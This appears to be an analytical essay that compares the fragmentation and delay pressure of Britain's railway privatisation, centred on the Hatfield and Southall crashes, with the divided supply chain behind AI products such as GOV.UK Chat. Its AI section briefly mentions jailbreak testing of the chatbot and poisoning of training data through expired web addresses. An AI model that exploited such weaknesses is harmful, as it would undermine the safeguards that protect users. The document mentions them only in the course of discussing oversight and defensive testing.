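# How fragmentation and speed pressure affect AI safety oversight, judged against Britain's railway privatisation

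## The railway break-up and how AI safety work is organised

In April 1994 the British government began to break up British Rail, the state organisation that ran the country's main-line trains and track. About 100 organisations took over its work, and the government sold nearly all of them within a few years. Four fatal accidents between 1997 and 2002 led to a long argument over whether the break-up had made the railway more dangerous.

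That argument is relevant to AI safety because the work there is also spread over many organisations. One company trains a model, another runs it on its servers and a third builds a product on it. Outside bodies test some of the result, and the leading companies are racing each other to release models. If dividing the railway did weaken the control of safety, AI may have the same weakness.

### How Britain divided its railway

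Railtrack, a new company, took over the track, signals and stations. It employed few people to maintain the track and hired contractors such as Balfour Beatty and Jarvis instead. Twenty-five companies ran passenger trains under franchises, which are contracts with the government to provide a set of services for some years. They paid Railtrack to use the track and rented most of their trains from three leasing companies. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, oversaw all these companies.

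In May 2002, a passenger from King's Cross to King's Lynn travelled with a train company called WAGN, over points (movable rails that switch a train between tracks) that Railtrack owned and Jarvis maintained. British Rail had previously been responsible for all of this. After the break-up, Jarvis had to find any loose nut in the points, Railtrack had to set the standard and check the work, and WAGN had to report it if its passengers felt a jolt.

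The safety case was supposed to keep safety managed consistently across the separate railway companies. It is a documented argument, with evidence, that an operation is acceptably safe, and its author submits it to someone who can reject it. Railtrack submitted its safety case to the HSE. The train companies at first submitted theirs to Railtrack, which therefore judged the safety of customers whose payments it depended on.

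In January 1993 the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw the HSE, reported on the government's plan and warned that important matters could fall between the different parties' safety arrangements. Its chairman, Sir John Cullen (not the Lord Cullen who later led an inquiry), repeated the concern that August to a room of would-be rail contractors. According to Clement (1993), in *Rail sell-off 'could increase accidents'*, he told them that newcomers might have little or no experience of running a railway, and that accidents could become more frequent and perhaps more severe if the industry failed to set up adequate controls. He wanted every outside operator to show that it could identify risks, establish chains of responsibility and co-operate with the other companies. The Department of Transport replied that it had accepted all the commission's recommendations so far, and much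 of the later dispute is about whether the controls the government adopted were good enough.

### The accidents and the inquiries

- 19 September 1997, Southall: a passenger train passed a red signal and hit a freight train; seven people died.
- 5 October 1999, Ladbroke Grove: a train passed a red signal and met another head on; 31 people died.
- 17 October 2000, Hatfield: a cracked rail broke up under an express; four people died.
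- 10 May 2002, Potters Bar: a set of points came apart under a train; seven people died.

The Southall and Ladbroke Grove crashes each led to a public inquiry, with witnesses and open hearings. Professor John Uff chaired the Southall inquiry, and Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, chaired the one on Ladbroke Grove. They also held a joint inquiry into train protection, the equipment that brakes a train when its driver misses a red signal. ORR, today's rail regulator, counts 200 recommendations from Lord Cullen's two reports and the joint inquiry.

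According to the Ministry of Justice's summary, Lord Cullen was asked to draw lessons from the crash, to examine what accidents since the Clapham collision of 1988 showed about safety management and whether the system of regulation was appropriate, and to recommend improvements. He took evidence from 311 witnesses, and his report of June 2001 made 89 recommendations. A further report, on safety management and regulation, followed on 20 September 2001. *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, by the trade-union law firm Thompsons, points out that he could consider the implications of privatisation but not who should own the railway. He therefore should not be cited as having ruled for or against private ownership.

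There was no public inquiry into the Hatfield or Potters Bar crashes. The HSE investigated Hatfield and shared its technical findings with the industry's own investigators, but its *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* explains that the final report had to wait until the position on possible legal proceedings was clear. The final report came out in July 2006, according to the North Mymms History Project (2023), a local history group.

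The official response to the Potters Bar crash took even longer. *Potters Bar derailment* (Cartledge, 2010), a paper for the passenger watchdog London TravelWatch, gives the timeline. The HSE reported in 2003 and an industry safety body in 2005. Bereaved families went to the High Court to challenge the government's refusal to hold a public inquiry, but the court ruled in 2006 that an extended inquest would be enough. The inquest opened in June 2010, eight years after the crash. Lord Cullen's inquiry had finished before the crash, so no public inquiry covers all four accidents.

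Railtrack went into administration, a form of insolvency, about two weeks after Lord Cullen's second report, and a not-for-profit company, Network Rail, took over the track in 2002. The government is now undoing most of the rest of the privatisation. A new public body, Great British Railways, will run most of the infrastructure and most passenger services in England, according to the British Safety Council's *Great British Railways reform brings opportunities but we mustn't compromise safety*.

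### Following one AI product along the chain

An AI supply chain consists of the organisations that supply data, train a model, host it, build products on it, test it and deploy it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) traces these chains back several decades, to firms that outsourced the labelling of data. They multiplied once general-purpose models let companies add AI to a product without training a model. The two most important roles are the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which puts it to use in a product or service.

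The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that uses the British government's published guidance to answer questions. It is convenient to trace because the officials who built it have written so much about it. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record of October 2025, lists who supplies what, and GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the engineering and the tests.

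Data enters the chatbot at two points. The first is the training of Claude, the language model inside it, on text that GDS had no part in choosing. Developers often gather such text from across the web. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that the people who write web pages and the sites that host them may not know that a dataset includes their work. They may therefore check nothing. The developer who trains on the dataset may not see that a page has changed since someone listed it, and an attacker can exploit this by taking over an expired web address that the dataset still links to. The second is the guidance itself, which Claude reads when it answers. GDS checks this guidance by starting from more than 700,000 pages, removing the kinds of document likely to hold personal data, and keeping about 100,000.

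The developer is Anthropic. A developer normally tests the model itself, for example to see whether it would help someone build a weapon and how easily a user can talk it out of a refusal. DSIT's record lists Anthropic's role in the chatbot as advice and engineering support, but contains nothing about the company's own safety tests, which Anthropic publishes separately.

Amazon Web Services, the cloud platform, runs a private copy of Claude inside the government's own account, so only people with access to that account can reach the data. Platforms normally focus on this kind of security and much less on the content of a model's answers. Amazon is also a developer, because it supplies a smaller model that matches each question to relevant pages. Firms often hold more than one role. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes firms that provide infrastructure, models and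 finished products all at once.

The product team at GDS does most of the checking of the chatbot as a whole. It tests changes against stored questions with ideal answers, and specialists read logs of real conversations. One filter blocks unsuitable questions before Claude answers, and a second filter, also a language model, checks the answer before the user sees it. Claude models are the only ones DSIT lists for such work, so the second filter appears to come from the same developer as the model it checks.

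An external evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, helped GDS try to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or trick it into producing output it should not. The institute and a separate IT security check both found the chatbot resilient overall, but said that no one could guarantee every attempt would fail. The institute also tests AI developers' models directly. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that Anthropic had given British and American government researchers access to Claude at different stages of development, and that OpenAI had given the institute test models with the guardrails removed. The institute is outside Anthropic, but it belongs to the same department as GDS, and DSIT's record mentions no power for it to stop a launch.

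GDS is also the deployer, the party that normally decides who gets access and monitors what happens next. It planned a four-week test with at most 2,000 people, and in May 2026 it announced that it was opening the chatbot to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app. Automatic monitoring now flags possible problems for staff to review. DSIT relies on users to check each answer themselves, and they get links to the source pages and a reminder to read them.

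GOV.UK Chat probably had more help with safety than most chatbots get. Baroness Lloyd told Parliament in a ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that both Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had worked with the team on the chatbot's guardrails. A small firm building a chatbot on the same model could not expect that much attention and would depend on what the companies further up the supply chain chose to publish.

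That dependence is mutual. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from a US government agency, notes that developers know things about the model that others don't, while deployers know the setting in which it will do good or harm. It concludes that developers should tell deployers what the model is for, and that deployers should report back what it did. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues, using the example of a customer-service chatbot, that the parties may not see what the others' components are doing, let alone the whole chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) goes further and finds that no single entity controls the chain from end to end. The railway after 1994 was better placed in one respect, because Railtrack had the formal job of controlling the network.

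### Terms for comparing the two

The AI entries below are illustrations of what each term would cover, except where they name GOV.UK Chat or its suppliers.

| Term | Meaning | On the railway | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety oversight | The checking of safety-critical work by someone with the knowledge to judge it and the power to stop it | An HSE inspector who can forbid the use of unsafe equipment | A reviewer who understands the test results and can hold back a release |
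| Fragmentation | The division of one system's operation, upkeep and safety work among separate organisations or teams with their own goals and records | WAGN, Railtrack and Jarvis at Potters Bar | Anthropic, Amazon and GDS behind GOV.UK Chat |
| Speed pressure | Rewards and penalties that favour running or releasing on time over checking first | Payments that companies owed each other for late trains | A launch date chosen to beat a competitor |
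| Interface | A point where one organisation's responsibility ends and another's begins | A report of a rough ride on its way from the train company to the track contractor | An update to Claude, which Anthropic makes and GDS has to watch for |
| Informed buyer | An organisation that contracts work out but keeps enough expertise to specify it and judge the result | A track owner with engineers who can tell a good rail inspection from a bad one | A product team that tests a bought-in model on its own questions |
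| Safety case | A documented argument, with evidence, that an operation is acceptably safe, submitted to someone who can reject it | Railtrack's submission to the HSE | A developer's argument for release, put to a body that can refuse it |
| Diffusion of responsibility | The tendency of each party to check less because others are also expected to check | Owner and contractor each trusting the other's inspection | A deployer skipping a test because the developer "must have done it" |
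| Precursor | A warning event or condition that can be counted before a disaster happens | Eight earlier occasions, by Thompsons' account, when drivers passed the Ladbroke Grove signal at red | A successful jailbreak that monitoring picks up before anyone comes to harm |

Many AI documents set out evidence that a model is safe, but they are safety cases in the railway's sense only if a reader has the power to reject them.

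### Three explanations and an analogy

Critics of the break-up argue that fragmentation itself made the railway less safe, because it scattered the knowledge and control that safety had depended on. Others blame speed pressure, because companies earned money by running trains and lost it by stopping them for checks. A third group disputes both explanations, arguing that safety did not measurably worsen and that a few terrible crashes have drawn attention away from a record that kept improving.

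Fragmentation and speed pressure could easily have contributed to accidents together, since the contracts that divided the railway also set who paid for delays. The statistical objection applies to both explanations. If accidents were no more common than they would have been under British Rail, there was no general rise to explain, although either factor might still account for a particular crash.

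Applying the railway's experience to AI is an argument from analogy, and it needs testing because it holds only if AI shares whatever caused the railway's problems. A long chain of contracts in both is not enough by itself. There are also obvious differences. Britain divided a railway that had worked as one organisation and had decades of accident records, so researchers can compare safety before and after the break-up. The AI supply chain was fragmented from the start, so it has no such baseline. Faults can also spread differently, since a broken rail endangers the trains that run over it, while a fault in a widely used model can appear in every product built on that model.

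## The case that dividing the work erodes safety knowledge

People who blame fragmentation for the crashes usually have a particular chain of events in mind:

1. A railway contracts out its maintenance, and the people who understand the track leave with the work.
2. The company that pays for the work keeps too few experts to judge it, so it stops being an informed buyer.
3. Some dangers come from the way one company's equipment acts on another's, and no company has the job of watching for them.
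4. Inspections and audits carry on, but they turn into paperwork, because the people who read the results can't tell good work from bad.

The Hatfield crash is the best test of this claim, because investigators and prosecutors spent almost six years working out who had known what about one length of rail.

### How the rail cracked

The 12.10 train from King's Cross to Leeds was travelling at 115 mph round a curve at Welham Green, just south of Hatfield, when the outer rail broke up under it. The buffet car hit two of the structures that carry the overhead wires, which caused all four deaths. More than 70 people were injured.

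The rail had failed through rolling contact fatigue, cracking that occurs when wheels repeatedly press and drag on the same strip of steel. Roger Kemp explains in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* that the surface of a rail flexes and springs back under a moderate load. Under a heavier load it deforms slightly but permanently, and after enough wheels have passed it can crack. When the cracks start on the gauge corner, the inner top edge of the rail, engineers call the problem gauge corner cracking.

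North Mymms History Project's *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023) quotes Tom Winsor, then the rail regulator, on hairline fractures that the naked eye may miss. At first they grow at a shallow angle a few millimetres below the surface, and bits of metal may flake off above them. The main danger comes when a crack turns downwards. A newly made rail cools from the outside in, so its skin hardens first and its core shrinks afterwards. This leaves the skin in compression, which slows a crack, and the core in tension, which speeds it up.

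These cracks also lie so close together that a rail can shatter along its length instead of snapping at one point. According to Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, a shattered rail is more likely to derail a train because the wheel loses contact with the rail head. At Welham Green, 35 metres of rail broke into more than 300 pieces, the next 44 metres stayed intact, and another 54 metres broke up.

Ultrasonic testing sends sound into the rail and records the echoes from any flaws, but closely packed cracks near the surface can mask the signal. Railtrack relied on this testing, although according to BreakingNews.ie, the HSE found that the techniques did not appear to have been developed for this kind of crack. The usual treatment is to grind off the damaged surface while the cracks are still shallow, because a rail with deep cracks has to be replaced.

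### Twenty-one months of warnings

Most of the dates below come from Adrian Gray's book *East Coast Main Line Disasters*, which the North Mymms volunteers quote at length. The others come from the prosecution at the later trial and from Kemp's reading of the official report.

- **1970s:** British Rail's technical centre studied rolling contact fatigue.
- **January 1999:** By this date, according to the prosecution, somebody had identified the rail at the crash site as faulty.
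- **Late 1999:** A rail in Durham alarmed Railtrack's engineers. A letter that December warned that Railtrack's own track specification was not enough to guard against this type of fatigue.
- **Early 2000:** Engineers reviewed the whole East Coast Main Line and put the curves at Hatfield and Welham Green among their highest priorities. They planned to re-rail Hatfield first and to start on Welham Green in May.
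- **April 2000:** They decided that Welham Green was urgent and brought the work forward. The new rail arrived on 28 April.
- **May to October 2000:** The new rail lay beside the cracked one. The job at Hatfield had overrun, and the dates people suggested for Welham Green slipped as far as the start of 2001.

The industry's own inquiry found evidence that Railtrack had been aware of cracks in its lines slightly earlier, two years before the derailment, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report*.

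This history fits poorly with a simple version of the fragmentation argument. Railtrack's engineers knew about the cracking, found the site, ranked it and had the steel delivered. In 2002 the HSE's investigation board gave the direct cause as a train running at the permitted speed over a rail that staff had already identified as being in poor condition. Somebody should have replaced the rail or slowed the trains, but nobody did. Railtrack was reluctant to slow trains because delays were the target it watched most closely, and that reluctance could explain much of what happened even if no knowledge had been lost.

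But the knowledge was also limited. Ingenia's *Why Rails Crack* reports that few people had heard of gauge corner cracking before the accident. When Railtrack looked for it afterwards, it found so much that it imposed more than 1,800 emergency speed restrictions across the country. This shows that Railtrack had not understood the condition of its track before the fatal crash. A few engineers knew that the rail at Welham Green was bad, but they don't seem to have known how close it was to shattering, or how many others were like it.

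That ignorance was avoidable. In a letter to Railway Gazette, Mau pointed out that rails had shattered on this scale before. He called the break foreseeable, complained of "a shallowness of knowledge" in the British industry, and supported another magazine's call to bring back the older railwaymen who had left over the previous decade.

### How the inspections failed

Balfour Beatty had a seven-year, £368 million contract that covered this stretch. After the company had appealed against its fine, the barrister Tony Bingham went through its inspections in the construction magazine Building. The inspections had several layers, and each failed differently.

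Trackmen were supposed to look at every yard of rail once a week. At Welham Green they had about four seconds between seeing an express and its reaching them, so they often inspected from the path beside the line, from which a hairline crack on the far edge of a rail is close to invisible. One inspector admitted that his checks were useless. The last visual check took place in the week before the crash.

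A section manager was meant to make a more careful inspection every eight weeks, but he let the gap grow to five and a half months and forged a record of an inspection shortly before the derailment. A track engineer carried out the two-yearly check two months before the crash, yet trains still ran at full speed. The ultrasonic results pointed to danger, but they went to people who weren't trained to read them.

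Bingham reports that the trial judge agreed with counsel's descriptions of the local office in Hitchin, Hertfordshire, including "the blind leading the blind". Some of this is ordinary bad management, and an employee of a state railway could also forge an inspection record. The ultrasonic testing fits the fragmentation argument better, because the machine worked and the results were documented and reported to management, but nobody had the knowledge needed to act on them.

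Kemp sets out the two underlying causes named in the final official report: Balfour Beatty's maintenance company had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively, and Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty's work effectively. Building highlighted the report's call for the industry to assess risk more carefully when it decides not to act. A series of postponements pushed replacement of the cracked rail back to 2001 without anyone at Railtrack having to decide to leave it in place that long.

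The courts found it hard to divide the blame. Balfour Beatty changed its plea to guilty on day 93 of the trial, and the judge fined it £10 million for safety offences. A jury convicted Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, which paid £3.5 million. In July 2006 the Court of Appeal cut Balfour Beatty's fine to £7.5 million because the gap between the two fines was too wide. The appeal judges, quoted in Gerard Forlin's *Death at work*, thought it "unfortunate" that the prosecution had not concentrated from the start on Railtrack's failure to grind the rails regularly and to get the defective one replaced. They also said the judge had felt constrained to pass sentences that did not reflect how much each company was to blame. Nobody went to prison. *Building* reported that the judge had already ordered the jury to acquit five executives of manslaughter, and that a corporate manslaughter charge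 against Balfour Beatty also failed.

Balfour Beatty apologised for its patrols and inspections but maintained that the accident came from "a systemic failure of the industry as a whole". Its spokesperson, quoted in Building, insisted that it had met the industry standards in force before the crash. As a convicted company, it had an interest in saying this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with a forged inspection record. But it had a point about the standards. The letter of December 1999 had warned that Railtrack's specification did not protect against rolling contact fatigue, so a contractor could have followed the specification exactly and still left a dangerous rail in place.

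### A buyer that could not judge the work

Railtrack was supposed to catch contractors doing poor work. In Kemp's account, it had passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to the contractors, and the official report contained interviews with the managers left to check on them. The zone's compliance and engineering manager said that discussions of track work at Hitchin, the office later described to the judge as a shambles, were too technical for him to follow.

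The zone's quality standards manager told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety". The job description asked for excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety and contractual matters. Someone at Railtrack had evidently understood what the post required and still filled it with a person who lacked that knowledge. This is the best piece of evidence for the second step of the argument, although it concerns one zone of one company and can't show how common such appointments were.

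For his second report on Ladbroke Grove, which covered the whole industry, Lord Cullen received evidence that about 100,000 people worked for about 2,000 contracting firms. Contractors sometimes checked the work of other contractors. Nobody properly tracked working hours, which was a serious gap because a worker could finish a shift for one firm and then start one for another. Training had also suffered. A firm has less reason to pay for training if it may lose the contract, and the trained worker, to a competitor in a few years.

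Cullen also had audit figures from DuPont, a chemicals company that sells safety advice to other industries, showing roughly 60% compliance with safety rules. That is poor, but it does not prove that dividing the railway caused it. Proving that would require a similar audit of British Rail from before 1994 that found higher compliance.

The recommendations that the HSE's Hatfield board made in 2002 suggest what Railtrack lacked. The board wanted Railtrack to start installing systems to record basic facts about its track, such as the number of defects, and retain them when contractors changed. It asked for a national database of rail condition and wanted Railtrack to judge contractors by watching the work and examining the finished track. It also asked for a way to tell contractors about a changed safety standard without a lengthy contract amendment.

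Thanh, Madelin and colleagues (2010) reach a similar view of the whole industry in *The need for a strategic approach on the railways*. They write that the Hatfield and Potters Bar crashes exposed how far privatisation had scattered records, data and expertise. They also conclude that privatisation made the railway less efficient, because track and train companies each tried to keep down their own costs without regard to the total, and a saving for one could mean a larger bill for another.

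### A danger that no company owned

Even with better engineers, Railtrack could still have had trouble with rolling contact fatigue, because the trains contributed to it as much as the track did. Kemp thinks the official inquiry largely missed this. Most of its 250-page report covered how the contractor inspected the rail and how Railtrack supervised the contractor, and it contained almost nothing about why normal running was cracking rails.

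He describes the fatigue as an emergent property, meaning something that a whole system produces although no one chose it and no single part contains it. It depended on decisions that different people had made for different and mostly sensible reasons:

- Designers made suspensions stiffer so that trains would run steadily at high speed. On a curve the axles need to swivel slightly to follow the track. Stiff suspension stops them doing so, and the wheels drag along the rail. The Mark 4 coaches in the crash were more than twice as stiff in this respect as the Mark 3 coaches of the 1970s.
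- British Rail specified one locomotive per train, partly to save money. It could pull with 190 kilonewtons of force, against 80 for each of the two power cars on the older high-speed trains, so the force on the rail was more concentrated.
- Wheelchair users needed lower floors, and lower floors called for smaller wheels, which press on a smaller patch of rail.
- Better crash protection and air conditioning made coaches heavier.
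- Track managers wanted to save on new rails by swapping worn left and right ones. The swapped rails fitted the wheels badly and made trains harder to keep stable.

None of these changes was big enough on its own to make anyone recalculate the effect on the rails. Kemp calls this "drift into failure", a phrase from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker.

After privatisation, it was unclear whether the train company or the track owner had to look after the equipment that greased wheel flanges, the rims that keep a train on the track. Investigators found after Hatfield that a large proportion of this equipment was not working. With too little grease, the flanges wear on curves and the wheels grip the rail harder, which adds to the rail's fatigue. Too much can spread on to the top of the rail and lengthen braking distances, so that a train may run past a red signal.

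Under British Rail, the chairman was accountable for safety across the whole railway, and every department could consult the same technical centre. Kemp argues that after the break-up, responsibility for many aspects of the wheel and rail came together only in the Department for Transport, a ministry rather than an engineering organisation. The strict commercial contracts also discouraged engineers from sitting round a table and agreeing on the least bad compromise, as they had traditionally done. Suppliers of new trains had to appoint independent bodies to certify that the vehicles met the standards, and Kemp says these bodies had a "tick box" culture. Ticking a box works for the width of a gangway, but no box covered rolling contact fatigue, which depended on about a dozen quantities that different companies controlled.

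Kemp has a stake in how the crash is explained. He was engineering director of the firm that designed the locomotive involved, and in October 2000 he was UK technical and safety director of Alstom, which by then had bought both that firm and the builder of the coaches. A train maker would benefit from attributing the crash to the industry as a whole. However, he declares all this himself, and his figures for stiffness and pulling force count against his own products.

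Gerald Corbett, who ran Railtrack at the time, has come to the same conclusion. Railnews' *Former Railtrack chief predicts eventual reprivatisation* (2026) reports his view that Hatfield resulted from the fragmentation of the railway under privatisation. He also has an interest, since he was promoting a memoir and it is more comfortable for him to blame the industry's structure than its management. But he also said that the crash was "manifestly" Railtrack's accountability, and he had offered his resignation straight after it. He objects to the division of the railway rather than to private ownership. He expects parts of the railway to go private again and would like to see companies that run both track and trains.

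After the crash, in 2001, the industry set up a Wheel-Rail Interface System Authority to co-ordinate work on the cracking, a shared problem that no single body had been responsible for. Railway Gazette gave it part of the credit for a far better understanding of the problem. Its members then voted to close it because, with 12 people and two companies facing trial over Hatfield, personal liability insurance for those who ran it had become prohibitively expensive.

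### What a second check is worth

Defenders of a divided railway can reply that it had more checks than British Rail, because a contractor inspected the track and Railtrack audited the contractor. Whether the extra check helps depends on what the second checker knows, as a simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows. The starting figure is loosely based on DuPont's 60% compliance, although breaking a rule is not the same as leaving a fault in the track.

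Suppose that 40% of jobs are faulty, and that a checker catches 60% of the faults and gets them fixed. The share of work that stays faulty is

0.40 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.16, or 16%.

This assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch every fault. Now suppose the checker lacks the knowledge to recognise half the faults, like a manager who can't follow the technical discussion. Those faults, which affect 20% of all jobs, always get through. The checker catches 60% of the rest and misses faults in another 8% of all jobs, so 28% of the work stays faulty. Adding checkers with the same gap in their knowledge hardly helps, because the figure can't fall below 20%.

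| Arrangement | Work still faulty |
|---|---|
| No check | 40% |
| One check that catches 60% of faults | 16% |
| Two such checks, fully independent | 6.4% |
| One check, blind to half the faults | 28% |
| Two checks, both blind to the same half | 23.2% |
| Two independent checks that each catch only 35% | 16.9% |

The last row reflects an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, his 2004 paper about guarding nuclear sites, argued that extra guards could make a site less secure. One reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each guard makes less effort because others are on duty. In this example, two checkers together catch fewer faults than one alone if each one's catch rate falls from 60% to below about 37%. Sagan also warned that backups can share a weakness, which is the blind spot again, and that managers who feel well protected may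 take bigger risks.

Sagan's paper does not measure how far effort falls on a railway, and Hatfield offers little direct support for the claim that people relax when someone else is checking. The trackmen inspected badly because they had four seconds to get out of the way of trains, and Bingham's account does not suggest that they relaxed because Railtrack was checking on them. The evidence for a blind spot is much better, because neither the people who received the ultrasonic results nor the managers who audited them had the training to see what was wrong.

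The arithmetic also holds only if someone repairs every fault a checker finds, and at Welham Green nobody did. If a checker can see every kind of fault and catches 60% of them, but the railway repairs only half of those, 28% of the work stays faulty, the same share as for the checker with the blind spot. A railway that understands its faults but won't stop the trains can therefore end up with the same accident record as one that doesn't understand them, and training better auditors would help only the second.

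### British Rail, money and aviation

The strongest objection is that British Rail had not guarded against the fatigue either. It ordered the InterCity 225, the type of train that crashed, and Kemp concedes that its requirements for locomotives and coaches never included resistance to rolling contact fatigue. The manufacturer had won the order on a competitive bid, with two years to deliver and stiff penalties for lateness, so its designers had no reason to look for problems outside the specification. Kemp adds that British Rail had never been particularly good at managing the fit between wheels and rails. Its own laboratory had studied this kind of fatigue in the 1970s, so having the knowledge within one organisation did not ensure that anyone used it.

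This rules out the claim that privatisation created the hazard, but it is still plausible that the break-up made the railway slower to notice the hazard and worse at dealing with it. The rails on the Welham Green curve dated from 1995, the year after Railtrack took over, and the set before them had lasted 13 years. An undivided railway would have had the track engineers, the train engineers and the laboratory in one organisation when the new rails began to crack early, though we can't know whether they would have talked to one another in time.

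Lack of money is another possible cause. Kemp says that the track needed far more maintenance than the government had expected at privatisation or than the contract with Balfour Beatty allowed for. Network Rail later replaced and ground rails more intensively than either of its predecessors, but that required heavy investment in machinery and a 200% increase in subsidy. Kemp treats the shortage as part of the same failed design, but it is a separate fault, because a single state railway on Railtrack's budget could also have let its rails crack.

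An undivided organisation can also fail to understand its own equipment. A train derailed at Grayrigg in Cumbria in February 2007, after Network Rail had taken maintenance back in-house. According to SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment*, accident investigators found that Network Rail had "an incomplete understanding" of how to design, inspect and maintain part of its points, and that staff had missed an inspection. The gap in knowledge looks much like the one at Hatfield, although there was no contractor to blame.

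Kemp accepts that separate ownership is not dangerous in itself, and raises aviation as a counterexample. Separate organisations build aircraft, fly them, run the airports and control the traffic, and flying is very safe. He says safety depends on how an industry manages the separation. In aviation, the manufacturer remains responsible for an aircraft's design for as long as the type is in service, and a regulator can order every airline that flies it to correct a fault. Britain's railway had no equivalent arrangement for the fit between wheel and rail. Kemp thinks the government should have done "safety due diligence" before it broke up the railway, to establish who would take over each responsibility and whether they could handle it.

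Aviation therefore shows that dividing a system does not always make it unsafe. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that division is dangerous when nobody has both the job and the expertise to manage what happens between the parts. Even that narrower claim can't fully explain Hatfield, because by April 2000 engineers had said the rail needed urgent attention and its replacement was lying beside the track, yet trains kept running over the old rail at 115 mph for almost six more months.

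## The case that pressure for speed is the main cause

Railtrack could have made the Welham Green curve much safer on any day of those six months by ordering trains to slow down. People who blame speed pressure for the crashes start from that fact. In their view, an organisation that gains by running on time will check less thoroughly, even if all its engineers work for the same employer.

British Rail's record gives some support to the view that pressure for speed is the main cause. In December 1988 a signal near Clapham Junction failed to turn red because a technician had left an old wire loose in a relay room, and 35 people died. Anthony Hidden's inquiry found that the technician had taken one day off in thirteen weeks, during a large resignalling scheme. This was before privatisation, so there was no contractor or franchise to blame, and companies did not pay each other for late trains.

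### What a late train cost

After the break-up, staff traced each significant delay to a cause and assigned it to Railtrack or a train company. Railtrack paid the train companies if it caused more lateness than an agreed benchmark, and they paid Railtrack if it caused less. An emergency speed restriction over a cracked rail therefore cost Railtrack money from the first train it slowed.

In 1999 Winsor, the rail regulator, added his own penalty for delays. He told Railtrack to cut them by 12.7% in the year to March 2000 or pay £4 million for each percentage point it fell short. That July, a court had fined Great Western Trains £1.5 million over the Southall crash. Missing the target by one percentage point would cost Railtrack more than twice what Great Western Trains was fined for a safety offence connected with seven deaths.

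In his second report, Lord Cullen similarly compared the payments for delay with the fines for safety offences, and the fines looked like the weaker incentive. Suppose, with invented figures, that slowing trains over a bad rail costs the track owner £20,000 a day and the rail can't be replaced for 100 days, so the restriction will cost £2 million. If the chance of a fatal derailment in that time is 1 in 100 and the fine would be £1.5 million, the expected fine is only £15,000. A company that feared only the fine would keep the trains at full speed, although a fine is only a small part of what a crash costs.

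Now suppose the crash would cost £500 million in disruption, claims and repairs. The expected loss is then £5 million, so slowing the trains is cheaper, and it stays cheaper as long as the chance of a crash is above 1 in 250. Hatfield cost Railtrack hundreds of millions of pounds, so slowing the trains was probably in its financial interest.

Delay payments could still have done harm in two ways. Managers who underestimated the danger would have estimated the chance of a crash at far below 1 in 250, so this is again partly a problem of knowledge. Local managers also saw the delay figures every day, while no budget included the cost of a crash until one happened.

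### What witnesses told Cullen

Corbett, Railtrack's chief executive, conceded that chasing performance targets might have harmed safety. The admission was more awkward for him than his later complaint about fragmentation, because his own company had chased the targets. But he said only "might" and did not identify any accident.

Cullen's second report also mentions contracts awarded on a Tuesday for work starting on the Saturday. Four days is very little time to find qualified people, brief them on the site and plan how to keep them clear of trains. This looks like speed pressure made worse by contracting. A railway that employs its own track gangs can also plan badly, but its managers know who will turn up on Saturday and what those people can do.

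Winsor denied that performance and safety were in conflict. A respectable argument supports him over the long term, because broken rails and failed signals delay trains as well as endangering them, so a track owner who wants punctual trains for several years has to maintain the track. But the two can conflict in the short term. Grinding a rail closes the line tonight and prevents a delay next year, so a track owner can more easily meet a target for the twelve months to March by putting the grinding off until April. Winsor had also set the target himself, so he was not a neutral witness on whether it did harm.

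Cullen heard no specific evidence in this second part of his inquiry that anyone had put performance before safety. That counts against the speed explanation, especially since the rail unions took part and had good reason to give an example if they had one. But managers seldom record a decision to accept more danger in return for fewer delays, and nobody at Hatfield seems to have had to make such a decision. The HSE was investigating that crash separately, so Cullen's inquiry did not cover the most promising example.

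The other form of pressure people mention is traffic growth. Cullen's report puts it at "20% per year", which is far too high. The official passenger statistics, which ORR now publishes, show that journeys rose from 735 million in 1994–95 to 931 million in 1999–2000, an increase of 27% over five years, or just under 5% a year. Passenger-kilometres, which also count how far people travelled, rose by about 6% a year, and freight by about 7%. The 20% figure is much closer to the total growth in journeys over the four years from 1995–96 to 1999–2000, which was 22%.

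Growth of 5 or 6% a year still strained a network whose planners had expected little or none. Extra trains wear the track and leave less time between trains to repair it. But using Cullen's figure to show that the railway was overwhelmed overstates the pressure about fourfold.

### Southall

The 10.32 from Swansea to Paddington passed two caution signals on 19 September 1997 without slowing. Its driver saw the red signal beyond them too late to stop, and the train hit a freight train that was crossing its path. It is more useful to ask why nothing on the train compensated for the driver's lapse of attention than why he had it, because one driver's lapse is not evidence of either pressure for speed or fragmentation.

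The train had two systems that could have done so. One, the Automatic Warning System, sounded a horn in the cab at a caution signal and applied the brakes if the driver did not respond. It was out of use in the leading cab because staff had isolated it after a fault, and Great Western Trains had not repaired it before the return journey. Poor fault reporting and maintenance within one train company are weak evidence for either explanation.

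The decision to run the train anyway is clearer evidence of pressure for speed. A rule of the time let a train stay in service with its warning system isolated. Turning the high-speed train round would have put its other cab in front, but that takes time, and withdrawing the train would have meant a cancellation. The rule favoured keeping the service running. But it came from British Rail, so it can't be an effect of the new delay payments.

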